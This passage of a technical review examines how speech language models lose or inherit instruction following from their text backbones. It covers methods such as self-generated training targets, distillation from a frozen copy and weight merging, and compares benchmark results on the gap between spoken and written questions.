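Tang and colleagues saw the same trade-off. At one eighth of full strength, SALMONN followed instructions nearly as well as its backbone but was much worse at speech tasks. Guessing would identify a speaker's gender about half the time, so a score near zero suggests the model had mostly stopped giving a usable answer.

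"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for what happened to SALMONN. Training left Vicuna's original weights unchanged, so it can't have erased the model's ability to follow instructions. Instead, the added weights stopped the model from using that ability. When developers train the original weights, they may damage the ability itself.

One possible remedy is to train on more varied instructions. *ISA-Bench* (2025) reports that tuning Qwen2-Audio on instructions with varied wording and output formats raised the rate at which it followed instructions by about 9% for wording and 56% for formats. But the model could lose other abilities, sometimes giving only a few kinds of response that resembled its training data.

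### When the loss happens

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, tracked the loss of an older skill during training. They tuned the text-generating part of three speech models on 250,000 recordings of five Chinese dialects, keeping the encoder and adapter frozen, and measured transcription errors in both the dialects and standard Mandarin as training progressed.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, transcription broke down in all three models within the first few of 391 training steps. Two soon recovered and learned the dialects, but they remained worse at Mandarin than before. The loss on held-out data showed only a weak sign of the breakdown, so a developer who watched only that loss could have missed it.

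To test whether the early breakdown caused the lasting damage, Wang and colleagues guided the first steps with scaled-down updates from an earlier training run. This avoided the breakdown, but Mandarin performance still declined later, towards the same level as in the original run. A lower learning rate helped in some cases. At 10⁻⁵, FireRed-LLM learned the dialects with almost no change in its Mandarin, though the other two models still forgot some. The study measured transcription, so we can't assume that instruction following declines in the same way.

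### Letting the backbone write the answers

Developers can limit forgetting in several ways. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) lists mixing text back into the training data and using LoRA. Its own method adds new layers and keeps the original ones frozen. But protecting text ability can make speech harder to learn. Du and colleagues found that conventional methods which kept most of the backbone's knowledge failed badly on speech tasks.

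DeSTA2.5-Audio changes the training responses instead. Ke-Han Lu, who also led the work on Speech-IFEval, and colleagues thought that much of the forgetting came from using responses written by people or by other models. A speech model trained on those responses has to learn both what the sound means and how someone else writes. Their method trains the model on responses it generated itself, so it only has to learn what the sound means.

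Suppose a recording contains a woman quietly saying "If not me, then who?" The dataset it comes from already has labels for the words and the voice. A program turns these into a line of text:

[00:00–00:03] If not me, then who? (Emotion: Sad, Gender: Female, Volume: Very low, Speaking speed: Slow)

The program adds a prompt drawn at random from a pool of several thousand, such as a request for a brief description of the clip. The backbone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reads the description and the prompt and writes a response, which in this case described a melancholic, introspective tone. Given the same text, Qwen2.5 wrote a more literal sentence that quoted the words and listed the properties of the voice.

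During training, the model gets the same prompt, with the recording in place of the written description, and has to reproduce Llama's response. Only the adapter's weights change. The loss falls when the adapter's output affects Llama as the written description did, so the adapter in effect learns to supply the description from the sound.

Lu and colleagues made about 5 million examples in this way from 7,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds. The earlier DeSTA2 used only speech and a single prompt, "What can you hear from the audio?"

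DeSTA2.5-Audio followed 93.9% of the constraints in Speech-IFEval, compared with 93.5% for its backbone, which gives a forgetting rate of +0.4%. It also did well at tasks that combine sound with general knowledge. SAKURA, a test of reasoning about recordings, includes direct questions, such as which animal is making a sound, and two-step questions, such as whether that animal is a mammal. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, which was trained on 510,000 hours of audio, scored 81.2% on the direct questions and 49.1% on the two-step ones. DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 76.7% on the direct questions and 69.9% on the two-step ones.

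Part of this success comes from giving the backbone a transcript along with the adapter's output. Whisper produces the transcript when a recording contains speech, so the adapter doesn't have to convey every word, which makes it easier to leave the backbone frozen. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that text descriptions can't capture everything in a sound. On one group of tasks about phonetics and prosody, their model did worse than a system that gave Llama only a transcript.

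### Does it matter who writes the targets?

To test their explanation, Lu and colleagues trained several versions on 500,000 examples, changing only the model that wrote the responses. They also tried adding LoRA weights to the backbone. Perplexity here measures how unexpected the responses were to the Llama backbone. Dynamic-SUPERB has 48 speech classification tasks.

| Trained parts | Writer of the responses | Perplexity | Dynamic-SUPERB | SAKURA, two-step | Speech-IFEval |
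|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The backbone, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.61 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 91.5 |
| Adapter | The backbone, with one fixed prompt | 1.58 | 61.7 | 49.9 | 90.1 |
| Adapter | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 89.7 |
| Adapter | Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.2 | 32.3 | 90.9 |
| Adapter | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | failed | failed | failed |
| Adapter and LoRA | The backbone, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.61 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 91.2 |
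| Adapter and LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 84.1 |

When only the adapter was trained, Qwen's responses made the model produce repetitive or meaningless text after the fourth pass over the data. A Qwen backbone trained on the same responses did well, so the responses themselves were not bad. The failed model's internal states also contained little readable information about the sound, so the problem was not only in how it turned those states into text. Classifying emotion from them worked 20.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among the five options (20%).

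Lu and colleagues conclude that training on self-generated targets consistently works better than training on targets from other models, including larger ones. The table supports this for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama 3.1 70B, whose responses gave better results than self-generated ones on two of the three tests shown. Llama 3.1 70B belongs to the same family as the backbone and writes in a similar style, so similarity may matter more than using the same model. Perplexity doesn't fully capture that similarity, since Gemma's responses had higher perplexity than Qwen's but caused less damage.

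The last column separates the effect of changing the backbone from the effect of training on another model's responses. When the backbone was frozen, training on Gemma's responses hardly affected how well the model followed written constraints, though it made the model worse at understanding sound. When the backbone had LoRA weights but learned from its own responses, it also kept following instructions. The larger loss, about 10% relative to the original backbone, appeared only when the backbone could change and the responses came from a different kind of model. LoRA let the model absorb Qwen's style, which restored its performance on speech tasks but weakened its original habits.

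That loss is still far smaller than SALMONN's 50%. Variety probably explains much of the difference, since SALMONN trained on 12 kinds of task, many with short, predictable answers, while these models answered thousands of different prompts.

### A frozen copy as a teacher

A method from NVIDIA lets the backbone change but uses a copy of the original to keep it from changing too much. *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (Chen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting speech model, Diffuplex, whose backbone is a diffusion language model. The backbone starts with a block of 256 random tokens and refines them all in parallel, rather than writing one token after another.

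Chen and colleagues first trained the encoder and adapter on transcription with the backbone frozen. They then tuned all three on 600,000 spoken requests with text responses. At a low learning rate, the model wrote coherent text that had little to do with what the user had said. At a higher rate, its responses reflected the speech more, but it began to repeat itself and stop in the wrong places. Adding text-only data did not solve the problem.

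Their solution, text-anchored distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the original text model. The copy reads a written version of each request while the model in training receives the spoken version. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

anchor loss = KL(p_copy, given the written request ‖ p_model, given the spoken request)

Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect old facts. Here, however, one model receives a request as speech and the other receives the same request as text, so the penalty also teaches the model being trained to treat speech like text.

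The table gives scores on VoiceBench, from 0 to 100, without written-out reasoning. One of VoiceBench's nine parts is a spoken version of IFEval.

| Version of Diffuplex | VoiceBench | Spoken IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.1 | 77.2 |
| Without the frozen copy as teacher | 66.1 | 61.3 |
| With the backbone frozen throughout | 64.7 | 49.8 |
| Without the first stage of transcription | 29.9 | 15.1 |
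| Full method, with written requests | 90.1 | 81.3 |

The third row seems to contradict DeSTA2.5-Audio, which did well with a frozen backbone, but the two systems' inputs and benchmarks differ. DeSTA2.5-Audio's backbone receives a transcript of any speech, while Diffuplex has to get the words from the encoder's features. The constraints in Speech-IFEval are written, so a frozen backbone can read them directly. In VoiceBench the instruction is spoken, and if the encoder and adapter convey a constraint poorly, even a good backbone can't recover it. Freeze-Omni, another speech model with a frozen text backbone, scored only 23.4 on spoken IFEval.

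Text-anchored distillation shares a limitation with training towards text tokens. The teacher receives only the user's words, not their voice, so the model can't learn from it how to respond differently to an angry request and a cheerful one.

### How newer models score

VoiceBench allows a comparison with more recent systems because DeSTA2.5-Audio was also tested on it. The scores come from Lu and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, who enabled written-out reasoning for models that supported it.

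| Model | VoiceBench | Spoken IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 55.8 | 26.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 74.5 | 66.4 |
| Whisper transcript given to Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.8 | 76.0 |
| Diffuplex, with reasoning | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Omni | 89.4 | 88.7 |

The best recent models follow spoken constraints far better than Qwen2-Audio did. Part of the improvement probably came from better backbones and more data, so we can't tell from the scores how much came from preventing forgetting. Models that listen and speak at the same time do much worse. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 VoiceChat scored 17.1 on spoken IFEval, although Diffuplex reached 75.6 in that mode.

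Following instructions is harder in long conversations. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tests models on multi-turn spoken conversations, and some of its tasks require the model to keep following an instruction from an earlier turn. Leading models passed 25% of these tasks on average, and fewer when the instruction applied only in certain circumstances. On the whole test, Qwen3-Omni scored 24.3%, the highest of the open models that replied in speech. A Scale Labs leaderboard lists 34.7% for OpenAI's later gpt-realtime-1.5 and 36.1% for a Gemini 3.1 model with reasoning turned on.

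## Can speech models inherit instruction following from text, and how far do they still lag?

Spoken requests paired with good responses are scarce, but transcribed recordings are plentiful, and text assistants already follow instructions well. Some developers have therefore built speech assistants without training them on spoken instructions. These models can follow many requests, but most speech models still answer spoken questions less accurately than typed ones, a difference known as the modality gap.

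### Learning from transcripts alone

*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt called DiVA. DiVA learned from 3,500 hours of volunteers reading text aloud, with transcripts but no responses. Its backbone, Llama 3, stayed frozen while the audio components learned to make each recording affect Llama the same way its transcript did.

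Training reduced two distances:

input distance = sum over the transcript's tokens of ‖text token − matching audio token‖

output distance = ‖h(recording) − h(transcript)‖

The first compares the lists of numbers Llama receives for the text and for the sound. In the second, h is Llama's final internal state just before it writes the first token of its response. Because the output layer is frozen, two identical states produce the same probability distribution over the first token.

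DiVA needed both the input and output distances. With only the input distance, it often wrote incoherent text. With only the output distance, it replied directly to whatever the speaker said and ignored written instructions. When a prompt asked for a translation, this second version used the right language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full model.

Held and colleagues then asked 53 people to record things they would say to an AI assistant and to choose between two responses. The participants preferred DiVA's response to Qwen2-Audio's in 374 of 522 comparisons (72%), although Qwen2-Audio had trained on over 100 times as much audio. In a sample of 50 spoken questions, DiVA was the only one of four models that never transcribed the question instead of answering it.

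DiVA inherited Llama 3's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Llama 3 tends to classify serious text as humorous, and DiVA answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked whether a speaker was joking or being sarcastic. Like Llama 3, it also tended to write Chinese and Japanese translations in the Latin alphabet.

DiVA was also less accurate than people's preferences suggested. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, tested it on six sets of spoken multiple-choice questions. It averaged 43.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and its backbone scored 36.4 points higher with written questions. Multiple-choice exam questions are quite unlike both DiVA's training recordings and the everyday requests in the user study, which may explain part of the difference.

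### Adding instruction tuning to a speech model

DiVA's frozen backbone can't learn to produce speech. Du and colleagues wanted a model that could also recognise and produce prosody, so they changed the backbone's weights. Their method, SpeechCombine, builds on earlier work that transferred instruction following to new languages by taking the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's weights and adding it to another model that started from the same base.

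They used the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, and continued pretraining the base version on speech. The final weights are

θ = θ_base + λ(θ_speech − θ_base) + (θ_tuned − θ_base)

where θ_speech is the model after speech training and λ, set to 0.85, scales down the effect of that training. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 after speech training and 0.46 after the original post-training. Its final value is 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.545. No further training follows.

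The speech training used about 30,000 hours of recordings, mostly audiobooks. For each sentence, the training text contained a transcript followed by speech tokens. These tokens describe only prosody, using one number each for a word's typical pitch, pitch range, pitch slope, duration and energy. In 60% of cases, the text also included a caption describing, for example, a speaker who sounds angry, speaks at a medium tempo and emphasises the word "nose". Software measured the properties described in the captions, and a language model turned them into sentences.

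Half of the captions came before the speech, which gave the model practice in producing speech that fits a description, and half came after it, which gave practice in describing speech. The captions contain no requests, but they connect prosody with the words people use to talk about it.

### What the combined model can do

The table compares SpeechCombine with other systems. In the second row, the post-trained Qwen3-8B receives a Whisper transcript. The systems in the third and fourth rows use the same 30,000 hours of speech in more conventional ways. F1 combines the share of the model's chosen words that are right with the share of the emphasised words it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

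| System | OpenbookQA | Spoken maths | Understanding emotion | Detecting emphasis (F1) | Producing emphasis (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCombine | 86.6 | 90.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 31.4 |
| Transcript given to Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 94.6 | 55.4 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Speech training on the post-trained model | 78.5 | 87.1 | 47.2 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Speech training on the base model, then spoken instruction tuning | 80.2 | 87.3 | 48.9 | 2.6 | 20.7 |
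| Fun-Audio-Chat (8B) | 83.5 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 28.8 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 89.2 | 80.0 | 48.5 | 43.0 | 65.0 |

SpeechCombine kept most of Qwen's ability to answer science and maths questions. But it receives a transcript of the user's speech from an external program along with the speech tokens, which makes the result less impressive. SpeechCombine's lead over the plain transcript on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, may partly reflect extra instructions about the answer format.

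SpeechCombine's best result was in detecting emphasis, where it scored more than twice as high as Fun-Audio-Chat, the next best model of similar size. But it did much worse than Fun-Audio-Chat at understanding emotion. Du and colleagues attribute this to the captions: more than 15,000 hours of recordings had information about emphasis, but only about 100 hours had captions that mentioned emotion. The text model that received only a transcript scored slightly higher on emotion than SpeechCombine, so this test provides no evidence that SpeechCombine used the speaker's tone.

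SpeechCombine also beat the model in the fourth row, which was trained on about 10,000 hours of spoken instructions. The comparison isn't entirely even, because SpeechCombine wrote out its reasoning and got extra help with emphasis.

### Having an ability and knowing when to use it

The extra help was a phrase that opened the model's reasoning. When Du and colleagues only asked which word a speaker had emphasised, SpeechCombine tended to infer from the transcript which word ought to be emphasised. When they made its reasoning begin with "Based on the prosody", it used the speech tokens instead. The speech tokens were in the prompt both times, and the model could interpret them, but the question alone did not reliably lead it to do so.

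Further experiments help to separate the two parts of the problem.

| Version | OpenbookQA | Detecting emphasis (F1) | Producing emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.6 | 60.8 | 45.4 |
| Without written-out reasoning | 64.8 | 53.1 | 36.4 |
| No captions in speech training | 84.8 | 0.4 | 27.2 |
| No transcripts in speech training | 84.0 | 0.4 | 35.7 |
| In-context examples instead of the instruction-tuning change | 71.7 | 40.4 | 15.3 |

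Without captions, the model lost almost all its ability to detect emphasis, though it still answered science questions well. Text instruction tuning can't supply this ability, because text has no prosody. The model in the last row had speech training but none of Qwen's post-training, yet it reached an F1 of 40.4 when given examples in the prompt. The ability therefore existed before Du and colleagues added the instruction-tuning change, which made it easier to elicit with a request.

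A text assistant learns to answer questions about a passage from its words, and SpeechCombine also inherited this habit. It did not need a special phrase to produce speech with a given emotion or emphasis, possibly because a request to sound excited calls for particular speech tokens, whereas the model can give a plausible answer to a question about emphasis from the words alone.

Format was another weakness. Du and colleagues had to block speech tokens while the model wrote text, and make it more likely to start speaking afterwards. During speech training, the model also tended to forget the marker that ends a response, so they inserted it after 20% of the transcripts. A larger λ improved speech tasks but weakened text skills, and the OpenbookQA score fell from 89.9 at λ = 0.60 to 86.6 at λ = 0.85.

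The phrase "without Instruction Tuning" in the paper's title is true only of speech, because the final weights include the entire effect of Qwen's text post-training. SpeechCombine shows that a developer can reuse that training for speech, but leaves open whether a speech model could do without it.

### Measuring the modality gap

The simplest measure of the gap is a difference:

modality gap = accuracy with written questions − accuracy with spoken questions

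Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, use a ratio instead:

modality recovery rate = (speech model's accuracy with spoken questions / original text model's accuracy with written questions) × 100%

For example, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 71.3% on two sets of spoken questions. Its backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 77.7% on the written versions, so the recovery rate is 71.3/77.7, or 91.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni itself scored 76.2% on the written versions, so the gap by the first measure is 4.9 points.

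The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If further training improves a model's answers to both spoken and written questions, its recovery rate can pass 100% while it still does better on the written ones. A high rate can also be easy to reach, since a model that guessed among four options would be right 25% of the time, which is 32% of Qwen2.5-7B's score.

Averages can also hide large differences. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Kimi-Audio had an average gap of 3.5 points from its backbone, but it scored 22.6 points lower than the backbone on one set of questions and 14.8 points higher on another.

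### Similar representations, different answers

A natural way to close the gap is to make the model's internal states for speech resemble those for text. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested whether that is enough. They gave four open models the same questions in spoken and written form and compared the states at every layer. Their similarity measure is high when the parts of a question that are similar to each other in one form are also similar in the other.

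In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the two sets of states became similar in the middle layers. Hsu and colleagues then followed how strongly Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the right answer as the layers progressed:

margin = probability of the right answer − probability of the strongest wrong answer

Of 1,000 reasoning questions, the model answered 233 correctly only when they were written and 107 only when they were spoken. In the last six of its 28 layers, the average margin for the first group was 0.135 higher with written questions, and for the second group it was 0.230 higher with spoken ones. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers grouped the questions by which form the model got right. Still, the result shows that similar states in the middle of the network can lead to different answers, so training that only makes those states more similar may leave part of the gap.

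Qwen2-Audio's internal states for speech never closely resembled those for text, and it scored 43 points lower on SpeechMMLU, Xiaomi's spoken knowledge test, when questions were spoken rather than written.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. On questions about a chain of people who each say whether another is lying, Qwen2.5-Omni got 89.6% right in writing and 52.0% in speech. On questions about following directions, it scored 58.0% either way.

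*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that some speech models pass through a text-like stage, in which a transcript can be read from their internal states, yet still have a substantial modality gap. Possible explanations for the gap include errors in this transcript, the computation it takes up, and the length of speech sequences.

Shortening the recordings helps with some questions but doesn't remove the cause of the gap. Hsu and colleagues looked at 178 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni had answered correctly when they were written but not when they were spoken. Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected 61 of them, and trimming silences corrected 68. But the faster recordings raised overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, or about 22 questions in 1,000, so around 40 other answers must have become wrong.

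### Spoken instructions

These tests mostly score answers to spoken questions. Users also give spoken instructions about separate material, such as "Summarise this meeting". *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset, DoWhatISay, for measuring how well models follow such instructions. It contains 10 instructions for each of nine tasks in 11 languages, both in writing and in recordings by 19 speakers. Researchers can combine these with existing tests so that only the form of the instruction changes.

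The table shows results for Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged over languages and wordings. Higher scores are better, except for error rates. Phi-4 can't produce speech.

| Task | Phi-4, written | Phi-4, spoken | Qwen, written | Qwen, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech (error rate) | 16.7 | 332.4 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Translating speech into text | 75.8 | 57.8 | 80.2 | 68.6 |
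| Translating written text | 77.2 | 47.0 | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Answering questions about a recording | 36.5 | 11.2 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
| Summarising a recording | 43.2 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 43.2 |
| Reading text aloud (error rate) | – | – | 30.1 | 28.5 |
| Translating speech into speech | – | – | 72.1 | 72.1 |

Phi-4's error rate of 332% means it made more than three errors for every word it should have transcribed. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra words. Phi-4 could transcribe well when it received the instruction in writing.

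The third row is especially clear evidence of a problem with spoken instructions, because the text to translate was written in both conditions. Poor recordings can't easily explain the drop, since Whisper transcribed the instructions with an average error rate of 12.7%, and the error rates for individual languages did not account for the failures. When the task required spoken output, however, spoken instructions worked about as well as written ones.

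The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Qwen2.5-Omni read text aloud, its error rate was 8.1% with basic instructions and 49.3% with informal ones, averaged over written and spoken versions of the instructions. Tests that use a single written instruction can therefore overstate a speech model's reliability.

### Training on written and spoken questions together

Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap with reinforcement learning. Their method, TARS, uses about 10,000 questions in both written and synthetic spoken form. For each question, the model writes four responses to each form. A response to the spoken form earns

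reward = correctness + 0.5 × format + similarity of internal states + similarity of meaning

The last two terms compare each spoken attempt with a correct response that the same model gave to the written form, so the model gets some feedback even when all four spoken attempts are wrong. The method averages scores over spoken attempts only. If the average included written attempts, most spoken ones would score below it and training would discourage them.

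The table shows average scores for a version of Phi-4 Multimodal with about 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Spoken questions | Written questions | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 78.1 | 79.6% |
| None, with a prompt to reason step by step | 70.1 | 78.5 | 88.3% |
| SFT | 72.5 | 79.2 | 91.4% |
| DPO | 75.4 | 83.1 | 95.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on written questions only | 76.9 | 83.8 | 96.9% |
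| Reinforcement learning on both, without similarity rewards | 73.2 | 81.0 | 92.2% |
| TARS | 79.6 | 83.6 | 100.3% |

The fifth row is direct evidence that speech models can inherit from text. Reinforcement learning on written questions alone raised the spoken score by nearly 14 points, which is most of the improvement TARS achieved. Simply prompting the model to reason, without this training, produced about half of that gain. The transcription error rate stayed at about 4.2% throughout, so the model got better at answering spoken questions without getting better at recognising words.

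TARS narrowed the gap between speech and text scores from 14.9 points to 4.0, but did not eliminate it. Its recovery rate exceeded 100% because that rate divides by the original backbone's score, while TARS's own score on written questions had risen to 83.6%.

The similarity rewards helped Qwen2.5-Omni much less. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its recovery rate was already 99.2%. Rewarding similar meaning raised this to 100.0%, but adding the reward for similar internal states lowered it to 98.9%. Wang and colleagues think the internal-state reward was too restrictive for a model with extensive post-training.

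### Giving the backbone words and prosody separately

Cui and colleagues instead changed the input in their model, TextPro-SLM, which uses a modified Whisper to produce a transcript and, for each word, a list of numbers describing its prosody. They average these lists into one and place it before the transcript, so the backbone receives almost the same input as an ordinary text model. Training used about 1,000 hours of audio. Part of the training taught the model to reproduce the original backbone's responses to transcripts, an approach similar to the self-generated targets in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

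On six tests, TextPro-SLM had an average gap of 0.7 points, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Without the backbone's responses, the gap grew to 13.3 points. TextPro-SLM also identified speakers' emotion, gender, age and accent correctly 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

The gap between speech and text persisted on harder reasoning. On spoken maths questions, TextPro-SLM's gap averaged 5.0 points and rose to 10.9 at college level, while Qwen2.5-Omni's averaged 19.7 and reached 32.6.

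### Transcribing first

TextPro-SLM and SpeechCombine both give the backbone a transcript, so the obvious baseline is a system that transcribes speech and passes only the words to a text model. It can use any text model and needs no new training, but it loses the speaker's tone and takes extra time. The table shows accuracy on questions whose answers depend only on the words. All the systems use Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters.

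| Tests | Written question | Transcript | Qwen2.5-Omni, from speech | Improved speech model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, knowledge | 73.5 | 59.2 | 70.2 | – |
| Hsu and colleagues, reasoning | 72.7 | 67.4 | 59.9 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, two tests | 77.7 | 75.6 | 71.3 | 76.8 (TARS) |
| Cui and colleagues, six tests | 83.2 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 82.5 (TextPro-SLM) |

Transcribing first beat Qwen2.5-Omni in two rows and lost in the other two. Misheard words alone probably don't explain why it did poorly in the first row, because Whisper got only about 3% of the words wrong in a sample of these recordings. Cui and colleagues found that Whisper becomes less stable when a recording contains both a question and its answer options, so the transcript may lose the question's structure.

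TARS and TextPro-SLM both did better than the transcript by only one to four points, so transcribing first is still a strong choice for ordinary questions. The case for processing speech directly is much stronger when the answer depends on the sound. On a separate set of reasoning questions about speech, many of which involved stress, pauses or emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone. Differences in answer format contributed to that gap.

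### Leading voice models in late 2026

The best commercial voice models now do very well on clean, self-contained questions. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% on Big Bench Audio in May 2026, according to an Artificial Analysis post. MiMo-Audio had scored 60.2% on the same test with spoken answers.

Longer tasks are harder for speech models. *τ-Voice*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether voice agents can complete realistic tasks while following a company's rules and using its software. *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), QCon AI's announcement of a talk about the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Small misunderstandings early in a conversation can lead to wrong actions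 later. We can't calculate a strict recovery rate from these figures because the voice agents were not all built on GPT-5.

Newer models score higher. In October results for calls with heavy accents and background noise, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of the τ-Voice tasks and Grok Voice 3.0 completed 71.6% (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*). Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists the test as version 2.0, so the earlier scores may not be directly comparable.

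Artificial Analysis' overall index for voice models combines spoken reasoning, agent tasks, task success and listeners' preferences, as its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Grok Voice 3.0 led the index with 86.9, ahead of GPT-Live-1 with 83.2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live with 82.6. The index compares voice models with each other but doesn't measure how far they lag behind text models.

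GPT-Live-1's score also depends partly on a separate model, GPT-6 Astra. In these tests, the voice model had instructions to hand reasoning and software tool use to Astra. OpenAI designed GPT-Live to work this way. At its launch in July, it passed complex requests to GPT-5.5, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*. The voice model can keep the conversation going while the other model works on the request, so users can benefit from a stronger model's reasoning even if the voice model hasn't inherited it.
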